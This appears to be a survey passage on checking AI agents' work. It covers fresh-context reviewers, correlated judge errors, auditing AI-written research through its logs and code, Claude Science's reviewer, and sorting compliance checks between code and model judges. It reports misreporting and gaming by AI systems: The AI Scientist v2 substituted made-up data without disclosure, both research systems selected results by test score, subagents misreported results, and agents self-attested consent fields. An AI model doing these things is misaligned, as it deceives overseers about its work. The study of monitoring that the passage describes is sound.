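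The errors also appeared early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, which left agents plenty of time to build on them. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the false belief or other faulty state behind the error. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

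These figures need some caution because Claude did the annotation, with a separate session for each run, and the researchers report no measure of its agreement with human annotators. As a partial check, they compared the step where Claude placed the error's origin with the step people had marked as decisive. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of 88 runs. The runs came mostly from older systems, Magentic-One and AG2's CaptainAgent. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every run in which an agent used the evidence and recovered.

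In 74% of the runs, Claude thought that an independent judge reading the unused evidence would have found the error. This opinion is based only on the records, since the researchers did not rerun any task with such a judge. Claude also had the benefit of hindsight, because it knew that each run had failed and was looking for the reason, whereas a reviewer of live work doesn't know whether there is an error to find.

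An error can also carry over into a fresh context. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. A reviewer given the agent's plan as the task description could accept the same mistake.

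### Reviewers that found bugs without improving the result

A separate reviewer can find real problems without improving the outcome. Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*, describe a system that searches for improvements to the software around an agent. It tests additions on a few development tasks and keeps those that help enough to justify their cost.

One reduced version of the search added a reviewer that had not written the work and could read it but not change it. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the tasks, which were difficult software problems from Terminal-Bench. The reviewer found real bugs, but no failing hidden test became a pass, and at least one new failure appeared. Runs with the reviewer cost 2.1 times as much as runs without it, and the search dropped the reviewer. The result shows that a reviewer can add cost without improving test results, but Parashar and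 colleagues used only seven development tasks, too few to show that this is generally the case.

The search did keep a check that compares each note with its source passage before the note is stored, but in a different setting. In AMA-Bench, a system takes notes on long records of agents using tools and later answers questions from those notes. With GPT-4o mini, a small and old model, the check repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. This result measures repairs, not whether the answers improved. The tasks and models also differ from those in the software setting, so the result can't show that checking notes is better than having a non-author review code.

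A closer comparison for the note check comes from another reviewer on AMA-Bench, which checked every finished answer against the raw files. It rewrote 82 of 120 answers, correcting 5 and spoiling 9. A more cautious reviewer, limited to questions about counts and states, corrected 6 and spoiled 4. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, a reviewer similar to the first changed 22 answers, improving 2 and making 6 worse. In three of those six, it replaced a correct answer with a statement that the answer was uncertain.

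One explanation is that an early check only has to compare one note with one passage, and a repair helps every later answer that uses the note. A reviewer of finished answers has to reconsider the whole question and can end up rejecting a correct answer. However, the numbers are small, and they don't all favour early checks. On LoCoMo, a complete system with two answer reviewers scored 82.2% and the version the search kept scored 80.3%, though other parts of the system may have affected both scores.

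Anthropic reports better results with a separate reviewer for agents building complete web applications. The reviewer opened each application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and sent the work back if any score fell below a fixed threshold. This gave it evidence that reading alone could not provide, which may be why it helped more than the read-only reviewer in *Vestrum*. Even with the roles separated, the reviewer in early runs identified real problems, decided they were minor and approved the work. An engineer had to revise its instructions several times before its judgments became reasonable.

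Even then, the reviewer was worth using only on tasks beyond what the model could do reliably alone. Many parts of the applications were at that limit for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 could handle more of them without help, so the reviewer became unnecessary overhead on those parts.

### What the same model still misses

A fresh context doesn't change what the model finds plausible. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision models answer questions about medical images and then judge answers in fresh contexts, without being told who had written them. All six were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those from other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

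When the models answered again without seeing their original answer, they still repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time. A narrower question worked somewhat better. Where the original answer and a new attempt disagreed, the researchers had the model turn the disagreement into a neutral question about the image. For example, if the shadow was in the left lung in one answer and the right lung in the other, the question could be which side it was on. The researchers then put the question to a fresh session that contained neither answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

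A second model may find more errors because it notices different faults or because it is a better reviewer. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a follow-up with the same 150 planted errors, compared pairs of reviews. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 errors between them, while one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But GPT-5.4 found 64 in a single review, and the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

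Using a model from another company doesn't by itself remove shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each accepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$\Pr(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

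Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, halving the reviewer's error rate helps more than making its errors less correlated with the other model's.

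Gorbett and colleagues averaged the two correlations over pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families, using one method of reading judgments from the models' internal activity. With that method, actual joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. All 15 models had openly available weights, so the results may not carry over to the best proprietary ones.

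### When the reviewer lacks the evidence

Current models also struggle when the review request leaves out what they need. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 code changes. Half were wrong, and the researchers paired each wrong one with a correct change by the same author for the same request. They measured how well a reviewer told them apart with

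$$J = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) - \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{correct}).$$

A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that rejects everything or nothing scores 0. No model scored above 0.15. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Telling the lenient models to be more sceptical would probably make them stricter without helping them tell correct changes from wrong ones.

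The result applies to reviewers who have the information the researchers provided. It is far below the 0.99 AUROC that Khullar and colleagues measured in a new context. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that their baseline is a poor guide to code review in general. Some faults aren't visible in a patch because they depend on facts it doesn't contain.

In the hospital example, a fresh session might open the other five tabs because it would not have already assumed that the first was the whole dataset. It would run the same model, though, so it could make the same assumption again. Neither session could find the patients the clerk deleted, because both would be reading the same file.

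## Giving a reviewer the logs and code

Journals and conferences usually judge research by the finished paper, which doesn't reveal some of the faults in an agent's work. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much it helps to see the logs and code as well. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems of that time that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the written paper, and looked for four faults:

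- Poor benchmark choice: the system tests its method on easy datasets and ignores harder or more representative ones.
- Data leakage: the system uses test data during training, so the test score overstates how well the method works on new data.
- Metric misuse: the system reports whichever measure looks best.
- Selective reporting: the system tries several methods on the test data and reports only the winner.

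### A task with no answers to memorise

A model may have seen any public dataset during training and could score well from memory, so the researchers invented a task. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each row by combining several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" and "the first triangle comes before the first diamond". The system has to develop a program that learns from labelled examples to predict which rows the rule accepts.

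Inventing the task also let the researchers set a maximum score. If they flip 30% of the test labels at random, a program that finds the exact rule will match only 70% of them. The AI Scientist v2 reported a score above the maximum in 5 of 20 runs, including three scores of 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, and its papers did not always mention this. It had not looked at the test data.

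The systems made other choices for poor reasons. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the researchers shuffled the list each time. The AI Scientist v2 chose 18% of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it saw only the datasets' names, and 47% when it also saw the best previous score on each. The researchers found no deliberate misuse of metrics, but the order of the metrics in the instructions affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. It reported only the shape-based metric in all 20 runs where that metric came first, and both metrics in 17 of the 20 runs where that metric came second.

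### Choosing a result by its test score

The experiment on selective reporting shows most clearly why a reviewer may need more than the paper. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a program to one part of their data (the training set), compare versions of it on a second part (the validation set), and use a third (the test set) only once, at the end. If they compare many versions on the test set and keep the best, its score will be partly due to luck, as with the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's experiment.

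Both systems produce several candidate experiments and have a model choose the best. The researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects, picked so that the candidates came in the same order on all three sets. They then made a copy of each group and reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices in both versions. Each system chose ten times per project in each version, for 200 choices:

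| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second, third or fourth | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have influenced the choice. A reader of the finished paper would see one method and one test score, as if the system had used the test set properly. The four discarded candidates appear only in the logs. Developers could prevent the test scores from influencing the choice by hiding them until the system has chosen.

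### What a model auditor found

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah then had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit projects by the two systems. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They told the model which fault to look for and gave it a short list of warning signs. In one condition, the model read only the task description and the paper. In the other, it also received the logs and code.

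| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults found with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

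The false-alarm column shows how often the auditor reported the fault in projects that didn't have it. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, and the auditor did little better with the paper alone. On the scale $J$ from the code-review study, where a perfect reviewer scores 1, the auditor scored 0.03 with the paper alone and 0.48 when it also had the logs and code. The judge in AutoResearchEval also found more faults when it could open the files.

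Part of this gain comes from how the researchers built the test. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code to train on test data and edited the logs to match, but they don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, an auditor who saw only the paper would have had to guess. This is still fairly realistic, because a system that leaked data by accident wouldn't mention it in its paper either. The auditor also received the logs and code together, so the results don't show which helped more.

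Even with the full record, the auditor missed 22% of the faults and raised many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 papers have a particular fault. At the average rates, the auditor would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, so roughly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The problem grows when it checks for all four faults. If its false alarms are independent, the chance that a project with none of the faults passes every check is

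$$0.58 \times 0.78 \times 0.71 \times 0.73 \approx 0.23.$$

An auditor like this can show a person where to look, but its verdict shouldn't be the basis for rejecting a paper. The instructions required it to support each verdict with evidence, such as a piece of code, which makes false alarms quicker to dismiss.

A current model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025. The instructions may also have hurt the auditor's performance. In the appendix, the prompt for selective reporting describes that fault but ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received the same wording, this might partly explain why it found fewer cases of selective reporting than of any other fault.

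### Making the record a condition of review

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for any research that an AI system does by itself. Their results support this for faults that leave a trace in the record, but they warn that the method may not catch misconduct that never appears in the logs.

The rule would also need to specify which logs an author must submit. Someone could run a system twenty times on the same question and submit the best paper with the complete log of that one run. Nothing in the log would look wrong, even though the author had selected among runs as the selective systems did within a single run. A conference would find it hard to verify that no other runs exist, but a company reviewing its own agents' work could check easily because it can keep a record of every run.

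*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes bundling each paper with what a reviewer needs to run the experiments, so that an automated reviewer can test whether the results can be reproduced and whether they hold more widely. A reviewer may be able to tell that a program trained on its test data just by reading the code, but usually has to run the program again to find out whether a good result came from a lucky random starting point.

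### The reviewer in Claude Science

Some commercial software now gives a reviewer the record automatically. Claude Science is a desktop application in which Claude analyses data, searches the literature and writes reports for researchers. Anthropic introduced it in June 2026 with a second agent, the reviewer, that checks the first agent's work (*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026).

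According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer rereads Claude's recent responses, the plan the user approved, the saved files and the record of what ran, then checks whether Claude's claims match that record. It runs automatically after responses and periodically during long tasks, and users can request a review at any time. On the Pro plan, automatic review is off by default.

With every version of a saved file, the application stores a record for the reviewer to use: the surrounding conversation, a script for reproducing the file, a log of every command that ran, and a list of the installed software. Anthropic tells users to trust the log if it differs from the script.

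The documentation gives six examples of what the reviewer flags:

- Claude reports a computed result, but no computation ran.
- A number in the response differs from the one in the file it came from.
- A cited source doesn't support the claim.
- The identifier for a cited article leads to a different article.
- Claude skipped a step of the approved plan.
- The method that Claude used doesn't support the conclusion.

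Most of these involve comparing a claim with something in the record or a cited source. The last requires more interpretation and is also one of the most common faults Fei and colleagues found in agents' research papers.

Each finding appears under the message it concerns, with the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant part of the transcript. Claude's next message has to contain either a correction or a reason for rejecting the finding. The agents in AutoResearchEval had no such requirement and often left a flaw in place after describing it. Claude can still reject a valid finding, and the documentation doesn't describe anyone who settles the disagreement. The user can read both the finding and Claude's response, and since October 2026 can also open the reviewer's full transcript.

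Users can write extra criteria, which the application adds to every review. These criteria can't remove or weaken the built-in checks, but a user can turn off automatic review for a session.

Anthropic says the reviewer has two important limits. It does not rerun analyses, so it could confirm that a reported score matches the log without discovering that the score was a fluke. It also does not judge whether the method was right for the research question. If Claude analysed the hospital's spreadsheet, the reviewer could confirm that readmissions fell from 18% to 14% in the file, and it might object that a simple comparison of two periods can't show that the programme caused the fall. But it would not, by default, ask whether one hospital's records were the right data to use.

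Anthropic says the reviewer "reduces, but doesn't eliminate, errors", but gives no numbers, and nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of its accuracy. A useful measurement would include both the share of faults it finds and the share of sound work it flags. The reviewer does raise some false alarms. Anthropic (2026) fixed one kind in September, in which it reported working links to figures as broken.

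Early users have offered only impressions. Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, quotes researchers whom Anthropic gave early access. Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist, said testers had asked for a button that made Claude check its own output sceptically, and that these checks noticeably improved accuracy. Jerome Lecoq, who used the application to write literature reviews, found occasional mistakes and said researchers still had to check the results carefully. Lecoq also thought the model was not yet good enough at doubting data.

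### Two honest records and two rejected papers

A paper can match its record completely and still be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two studies that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

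Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing time. The authors of the original studies then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers:

| Criterion | Personality paper | Table-model paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
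| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and all the code that the agents had saved, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. Both agents had dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and both had supplied code to reproduce every result. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each error before the final draft. A reviewer that only checked the papers against the logs and code would probably have found little wrong with the results.

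The logs did help explain why the papers were weak. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It settled on the first method after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results, and never tried the other two. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. A reader of the finished papers couldn't have known this. But a reviewer can't tell from the logs whether five hours was too little, because that depends on how promising the untested methods were.

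### What the experts knew

David Africa reviewed the personality paper and Viet Nguyen the table-model paper. Several of their objections relied on knowledge from outside the run:

| What the agent did | What the expert knew |
|---|---|
| It recommended detecting trouble by comparing the model's confidence on old and new data | Two earlier papers had already proposed this or something more general |
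| It wrote its own version of a rival detector to compare with | The original code for that detector was public |
| It trained models on small sets of text and saw no harmful behaviour | Such behaviour is hard to produce even on purpose, so the training text could explain its absence |
| It measured how five personality traits relate to each other inside the model | Such a map matters if researchers can use it to design or find new personalities, which the paper did not attempt |

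Some of this knowledge is in the published literature, so a reviewing agent could find it with a good search. The third row is harder because the log correctly records that no harmful behaviour appeared, and only someone with experience of these experiments would know how little that means. The fourth row concerns the question's purpose, which Africa knew from helping to write the original study.

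Other objections required no special knowledge. The table-model agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "proof by example". In Nguyen's experience, those signals do fail, so the agent's results were probably right and only its conclusion was too broad.

The agents' own reviewers noticed this too. Each agent could send its finished paper to a subagent that saw nothing else. One subagent objected that the failure of six statistics did not rule out all the others. Another complained that the personality traits were "hand-picked", and Africa later made the same complaint. The subagents never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

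Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to emphasis. The subagents listed the most damaging objections among many small ones, and the agents treated all the objections as about equally important. Most of the subagents' verdicts were "weak reject", whereas the experts rejected both papers outright. The experts therefore also conveyed which faults were fatal. The quality of the subagents' judgment remains unclear because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

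The experts may have been biased, because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa's remark that the agent had missed the point of the original study could be fair criticism, a preference for Africa's own approach, or both. The study also covers only two papers, and stronger models have come out since. A second attempt at the table-model question with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses, although that agent did find real data to test on.

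Reviews like these take days of work by people who have already spent months on the question, and most questions people give agents have no such expert available. Experts can save some of that effort by writing down what they know. For example, Africa pointed out that the personality study needed a comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions. In Claude Science, a researcher could add that as a criterion, and the reviewer would look for the comparison in every later study. This works only for objections that an expert can state in advance, and Africa made this one after reading the paper.

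## Deciding which checks go to code and which to a judge

Once an expert has written down a criterion for reviewing an agent's work, someone has to decide whether a program can apply it. Suppose a financial firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether a disclosure went out in time by counting the business days between two dates, but deciding whether the conflict was material, meaning important enough to matter to the client, requires judgment.

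*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) uses this rule to show two ways of dividing the checks wrongly. If the firm leaves materiality to code, the code may clear every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm's records will show a pass for something nobody assessed. If the firm leaves the deadline to a judge, it pays for a model call to compare two dates. The first error is more dangerous because the false pass looks like any other pass, whereas the firm can see the unnecessary model calls on its bill.

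People can sort a short list of criteria by hand into those that code can check and those that need a judge. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) recommends this for benchmarks. When a model has to draw a diagram by writing code, for example, a parser can check the syntax and a judge can assess the meaning. But an agent in a regulated industry may have to follow thousands of rules, each with several conditions. Having a model sort the conditions would be easier, but even a small error rate adds up across a rule. If the model sorted 95% of conditions correctly and its errors were independent, it would get every condition right in a ten-condition rule only about 60% of the time.

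### Asking four models to sort 832 conditions

Rhodes had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each label 832 conditions as either mechanical, meaning a fixed check could settle them, or needing judgment. The models had to choose one of the two labels for each condition.

The conditions included 200 clear cases and 73 conditions from the rules of a credit agent already in use. Another 231 came from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers. The remaining 328 were synthetic.

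The models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 for each pair, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulatory text. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 conditions as mechanical, and Llama classified 145. All but two of GPT-4o's 41 were also on Llama's list, so these two models differed mainly in their threshold for leaving a condition to code.

The table shows both kinds of error. Some of the percentages follow from the precision and coverage that Rhodes reports.

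| Model | Regulatory text: judgments called mechanical | Regulatory text: mechanical conditions called judgments | Credit agent's rules: judgments called mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

No model was the safe choice in every case. GPT-4o was the most cautious on regulatory text but the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, where all four models too often left judgments to code. Rhodes suggests that those rules look mechanical because they name database fields, such as `customer_consent_logged`.

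The percentages for the credit agent are rough because only 24 of its 73 conditions needed judgment. The rule set marks 20 of those 24 as needing both kinds of check, and Rhodes counted them as judgments. Excluding them leaves only four conditions. GPT-4o got three of those wrong, and Claude Opus got one wrong.

The correct labels for the regulatory text came from another model, so Rhodes also had a person sort 53 whole FINRA rules. The models again agreed poorly with each other, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.48. This time all of them were too cautious, labeling 45% to 85% of the mechanical rules as judgments but only 3% to 18% of the judgments as mechanical. The poor agreement seems to be real, but the direction of the errors may depend on whether a model sorts whole rules or single conditions.

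All four models are now old. Rhodes later added a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length before answering, and it classified 92% of the credit agent's judgments as mechanical. This suggests that extended reasoning may not fix the problem, but the model is so small that we can infer little from it about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

Better instructions made the models agree more but didn't make them reliable. Rhodes gave them a decision procedure and eight worked examples. The share of conditions on which they disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. But on the 71 conditions where they newly agreed, they were right only 57.7% of the time. Their majority vote before the instructions had been right on 49.3% of the same conditions, so the instructions helped a little. Calling all 71 mechanical would have been right 74.6% of the time. With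 eight different examples, also correct, the models were right on 75.9% of the conditions where they newly agreed. On the credit agent's rules, disagreement stayed at 33%.

### Why agreement with another judge proved little

A cautious firm could leave a condition to code only if all four models call it mechanical. On the regulatory text, the models agreed on 33 conditions and were right about 32, but 153 conditions were mechanical, so this rule would have missed most of them. On the credit agent's rules, they agreed on 41 and were wrong about seven, because requiring agreement doesn't catch errors that all four models make.

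Rhodes therefore looked for a second test, and first tried having a model write a program for each condition, then comparing the program's verdicts with a judge model's. If the two always agreed, the program could presumably replace the judge.

Rhodes tried this on 173 conditions from the EU AI Act. For 43 of them, the program matched the judge on every case in a first set, and 34 of the 43 (79%) were in fact mechanical. This looks like a useful test until one separates the 43 into two groups:

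- For 16 conditions, the judge had given the same verdict in every case. A program that always returned that verdict would have matched it. All 16 happened to be mechanical.
- For the other 27, the judge's verdicts varied. Of these, 18 (67%) were mechanical, which is barely above the 62% among all conditions with varying verdicts.

Programs that matched the judge better on the first set also matched it better on new cases, with agreement rising from 30% in the lowest group to 77% in the highest. But this shows only that a program can imitate the judge. Suppose a judge treats every conflict worth more than $10,000 as material. A program that compares the amount with 10,000 will match the judge perfectly, including any mistakes. Yet the rule contains no such threshold, and a smaller payment from a client's main competitor might well be material.

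More capable judges don't avoid this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Their accuracy was 91% to 93%, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard approximation for the number of independent judges they are worth is

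$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4.$$

Choosing between responses is a different task from sorting rules, so the exact figure may not apply here. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the same weakness in panels of models that judge facts without looking anything up. When a panel's agreement looks risky, JuryProbe sends the claim to be checked against evidence.

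### Testing the check instead of the label

Rhodes's second attempt, a procedure called COVER (for "corroborate, then verify"), tests how the program behaves and does not ask any model whether the condition is mechanical once the nominations are in. The disclosure deadline can illustrate the steps:

1. **Nomination.** Several models label the conditions. COVER starts with those that all of them call mechanical, and can try others if the budget allows.
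2. **Writing the check.** A model turns the condition into a list of facts to look up and a rule for combining them. Here the facts are the date the firm learned of the conflict and the date it disclosed it, and the rule is that they must be no more than three business days apart. When the check runs, a model finds the facts in the record and code applies the rule.
3. **Structure.** COVER rejects a check that merely repeats one fact. A check that reads "the conflict is material" and returns the answer would leave the whole judgment to the model that looks up the fact.
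4. **Fields the agent cannot write.** Enough of the facts must come from fields that other software fills in, such as the time at which a mail server sent the disclosure.
5. **Response to changed facts.** Changing a fact must be able to change the verdict. If someone moves the disclosure date back by a month, the check should fail.
6. **Stability under rewording.** A program rewords each record without changing its meaning, and the verdict should stay the same.

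The last test is necessary because a model still reads the record. If $D$ is the set of records, $c(x)$ is the verdict on record $x$ and $r(x)$ is the reworded record, COVER calculates

$$v = \frac{|\{x \in D : c(x) = c(r(x))\}|}{|D|}$$

and requires $v$ to reach a threshold. A condition that fails any test goes to a judge. So does one whose check crashes or needs a field that the record lacks, which means that a broken check costs a model call but does not produce a false pass.

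The fourth test matters most for a rule such as "MUST NOT set customer_consent_logged=True without explicit consent". The credit agent writes this field, so if a customer says "maybe later" and the agent records consent anyway, a check that reads the field will pass. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) calls this fault self-attestation, meaning that the criterion is exact but the party under review supplied the value. COVER rejects such a check and sends the condition to a judge, who can read the conversation.

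The consent rule raises two separate problems, which COVER handles in the same way. First, the evidence is untrustworthy, which the firm could partly fix by using a signature service whose records the agent can't edit. Second, someone may have to interpret what the customer said, and a signature service can't settle whether "sure, I suppose" counts as explicit consent.

### What COVER achieved

Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 conditions, using 36 synthetic records of the agent's actions:

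| | All four models agree | COVER |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions left to code | 41 | 20 |
| Share of judge calls replaced | 56.2% | 27.4% |
| Judgments wrongly left to code | 7 | 3 |
| Share of decisions to use code that were right | 82.9% | 85.0% |

COVER rejected five of the seven conditions that the models had unanimously but wrongly called mechanical. It accepted the other two, so the third error in its column must be a condition on which the models were not unanimous. But COVER also rejected at least half of the 34 conditions that the models had correctly nominated. Its precision was 85.0%, against 82.9% for the unanimous vote, and with so few conditions the difference could easily be chance. COVER also fell short of Rhodes's target, which was to beat the unanimous vote's precision while replacing a similar share of judge calls.

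A model can answer a question the same way every time even when the answer requires judgment. One check in the study depended on whether the agent had given advice about restructuring a debt. The model that read the records gave the same answer each time it reread a record, but it was still deciding what counts as advice. Rhodes had the model look up every fact five times to see whether inconsistent answers would reveal which conditions required judgment. Consistency separated those conditions from mechanical ones no better than guessing, although only 20 conditions got as far as this test.

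A check can also pass every test while covering only part of its rule. One of the credit agent's rules contained three obligations, but its check covered only one. COVER cannot detect such omissions, because finding them requires someone to compare the check with the meaning of the rule.

These results come from one agent's rules and from records that Rhodes constructed, so they don't show how COVER would perform elsewhere. Still, they suggest that the fourth test is worth including in any system, because finding out which software writes a field takes little effort and doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

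### Choosing the possible checks before the agent starts

Rhodes addresses rules that arrive faster than people can sort them into checks for code and checks for a judge. Many companies have a shorter policy and can sort its rules before they deploy an agent. They can still use a model to draft the checks.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) limited the model's drafting to 34 conditions that people had already coded, such as whether a ticket is in basic economy or whether the customer has confirmed a change. The model read the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and matched each clause to one of these conditions and to the tools it should restrict. Such a list doesn't cover a clause that depends on what is "material" unless somebody has written code for it.

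A program then looked for drafts that could not work, and found structural faults in 37% of the 79 airline drafts and 13% of the 53 shop drafts. The shop's policy required authenticating the customer first. One draft turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated. The program fixed it by exempting those two.

The finished checks run before each action and use only facts from tool results and the customer's own messages, never the agent's claims. They greatly reduced the share of bookings, cancellations and other changes that broke a rule in a separate, hand-written set:

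| | Changes that broke a rule, without checks | With checks | Tasks completed, without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks was statistically significant. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the checks in place, because the checks blocked 226 attempts. The 66.3% figure depends on how one reads the policy, and drops to 36.8% if a single "yes" from the customer can cover several changes. So even a policy that looks mechanical can need interpretation, and whoever writes the code for it settles on one reading.

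A draft can also run without errors but enforce the wrong rule. In a third set of tasks, a phone company's policy told the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The draft did the opposite and prohibited payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule on recorded runs in which the agent had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. Replays could expose some faulty checks that COVER can't catch, but they require past runs and a way of knowing which ones went well.

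People make similar mistakes when they write checks by hand. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, did this for the same airline tasks. Four of their checks together raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. The check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the check on baggage was right in only 2 of the 42 cases where it did so.

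### Making the verdict binding

Getting a check's result to the agent isn't enough, as the factory agents showed when they computed a failing diagnostic and carried on. Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026), in *Beyond QASecClaw*, compared a model that receives a checker's result with a program that acts on it. The task was to decide whether 32 small Java programs could violate a stated condition:

| Who decided | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
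|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 12.7 | 1 | 18.3 |
| The model, given the checker's result | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| A program acting on the checker's result | 26 | 0 | 6 |

The figures for the model are averages over three runs. With the checker's result, the model reached a decision more often but was also wrong more often. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the program also reran each reported violation to see whether it was real, and the model didn't receive the results of those reruns. The model was also small, with 7 billion parameters.

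*VReAct*, the design by Afoud and Wu that requires binding verdicts, uses ordinary code to control the whole process. This code, the controller, selects each step and calls the model only to produce content. It runs the gates first and sends work to a judge only if the work passes them. Rejected work goes back to the stage responsible. After a set number of rejections, the controller ends the run and reports which stage failed, so the agent can neither overrule a check nor continue indefinitely.

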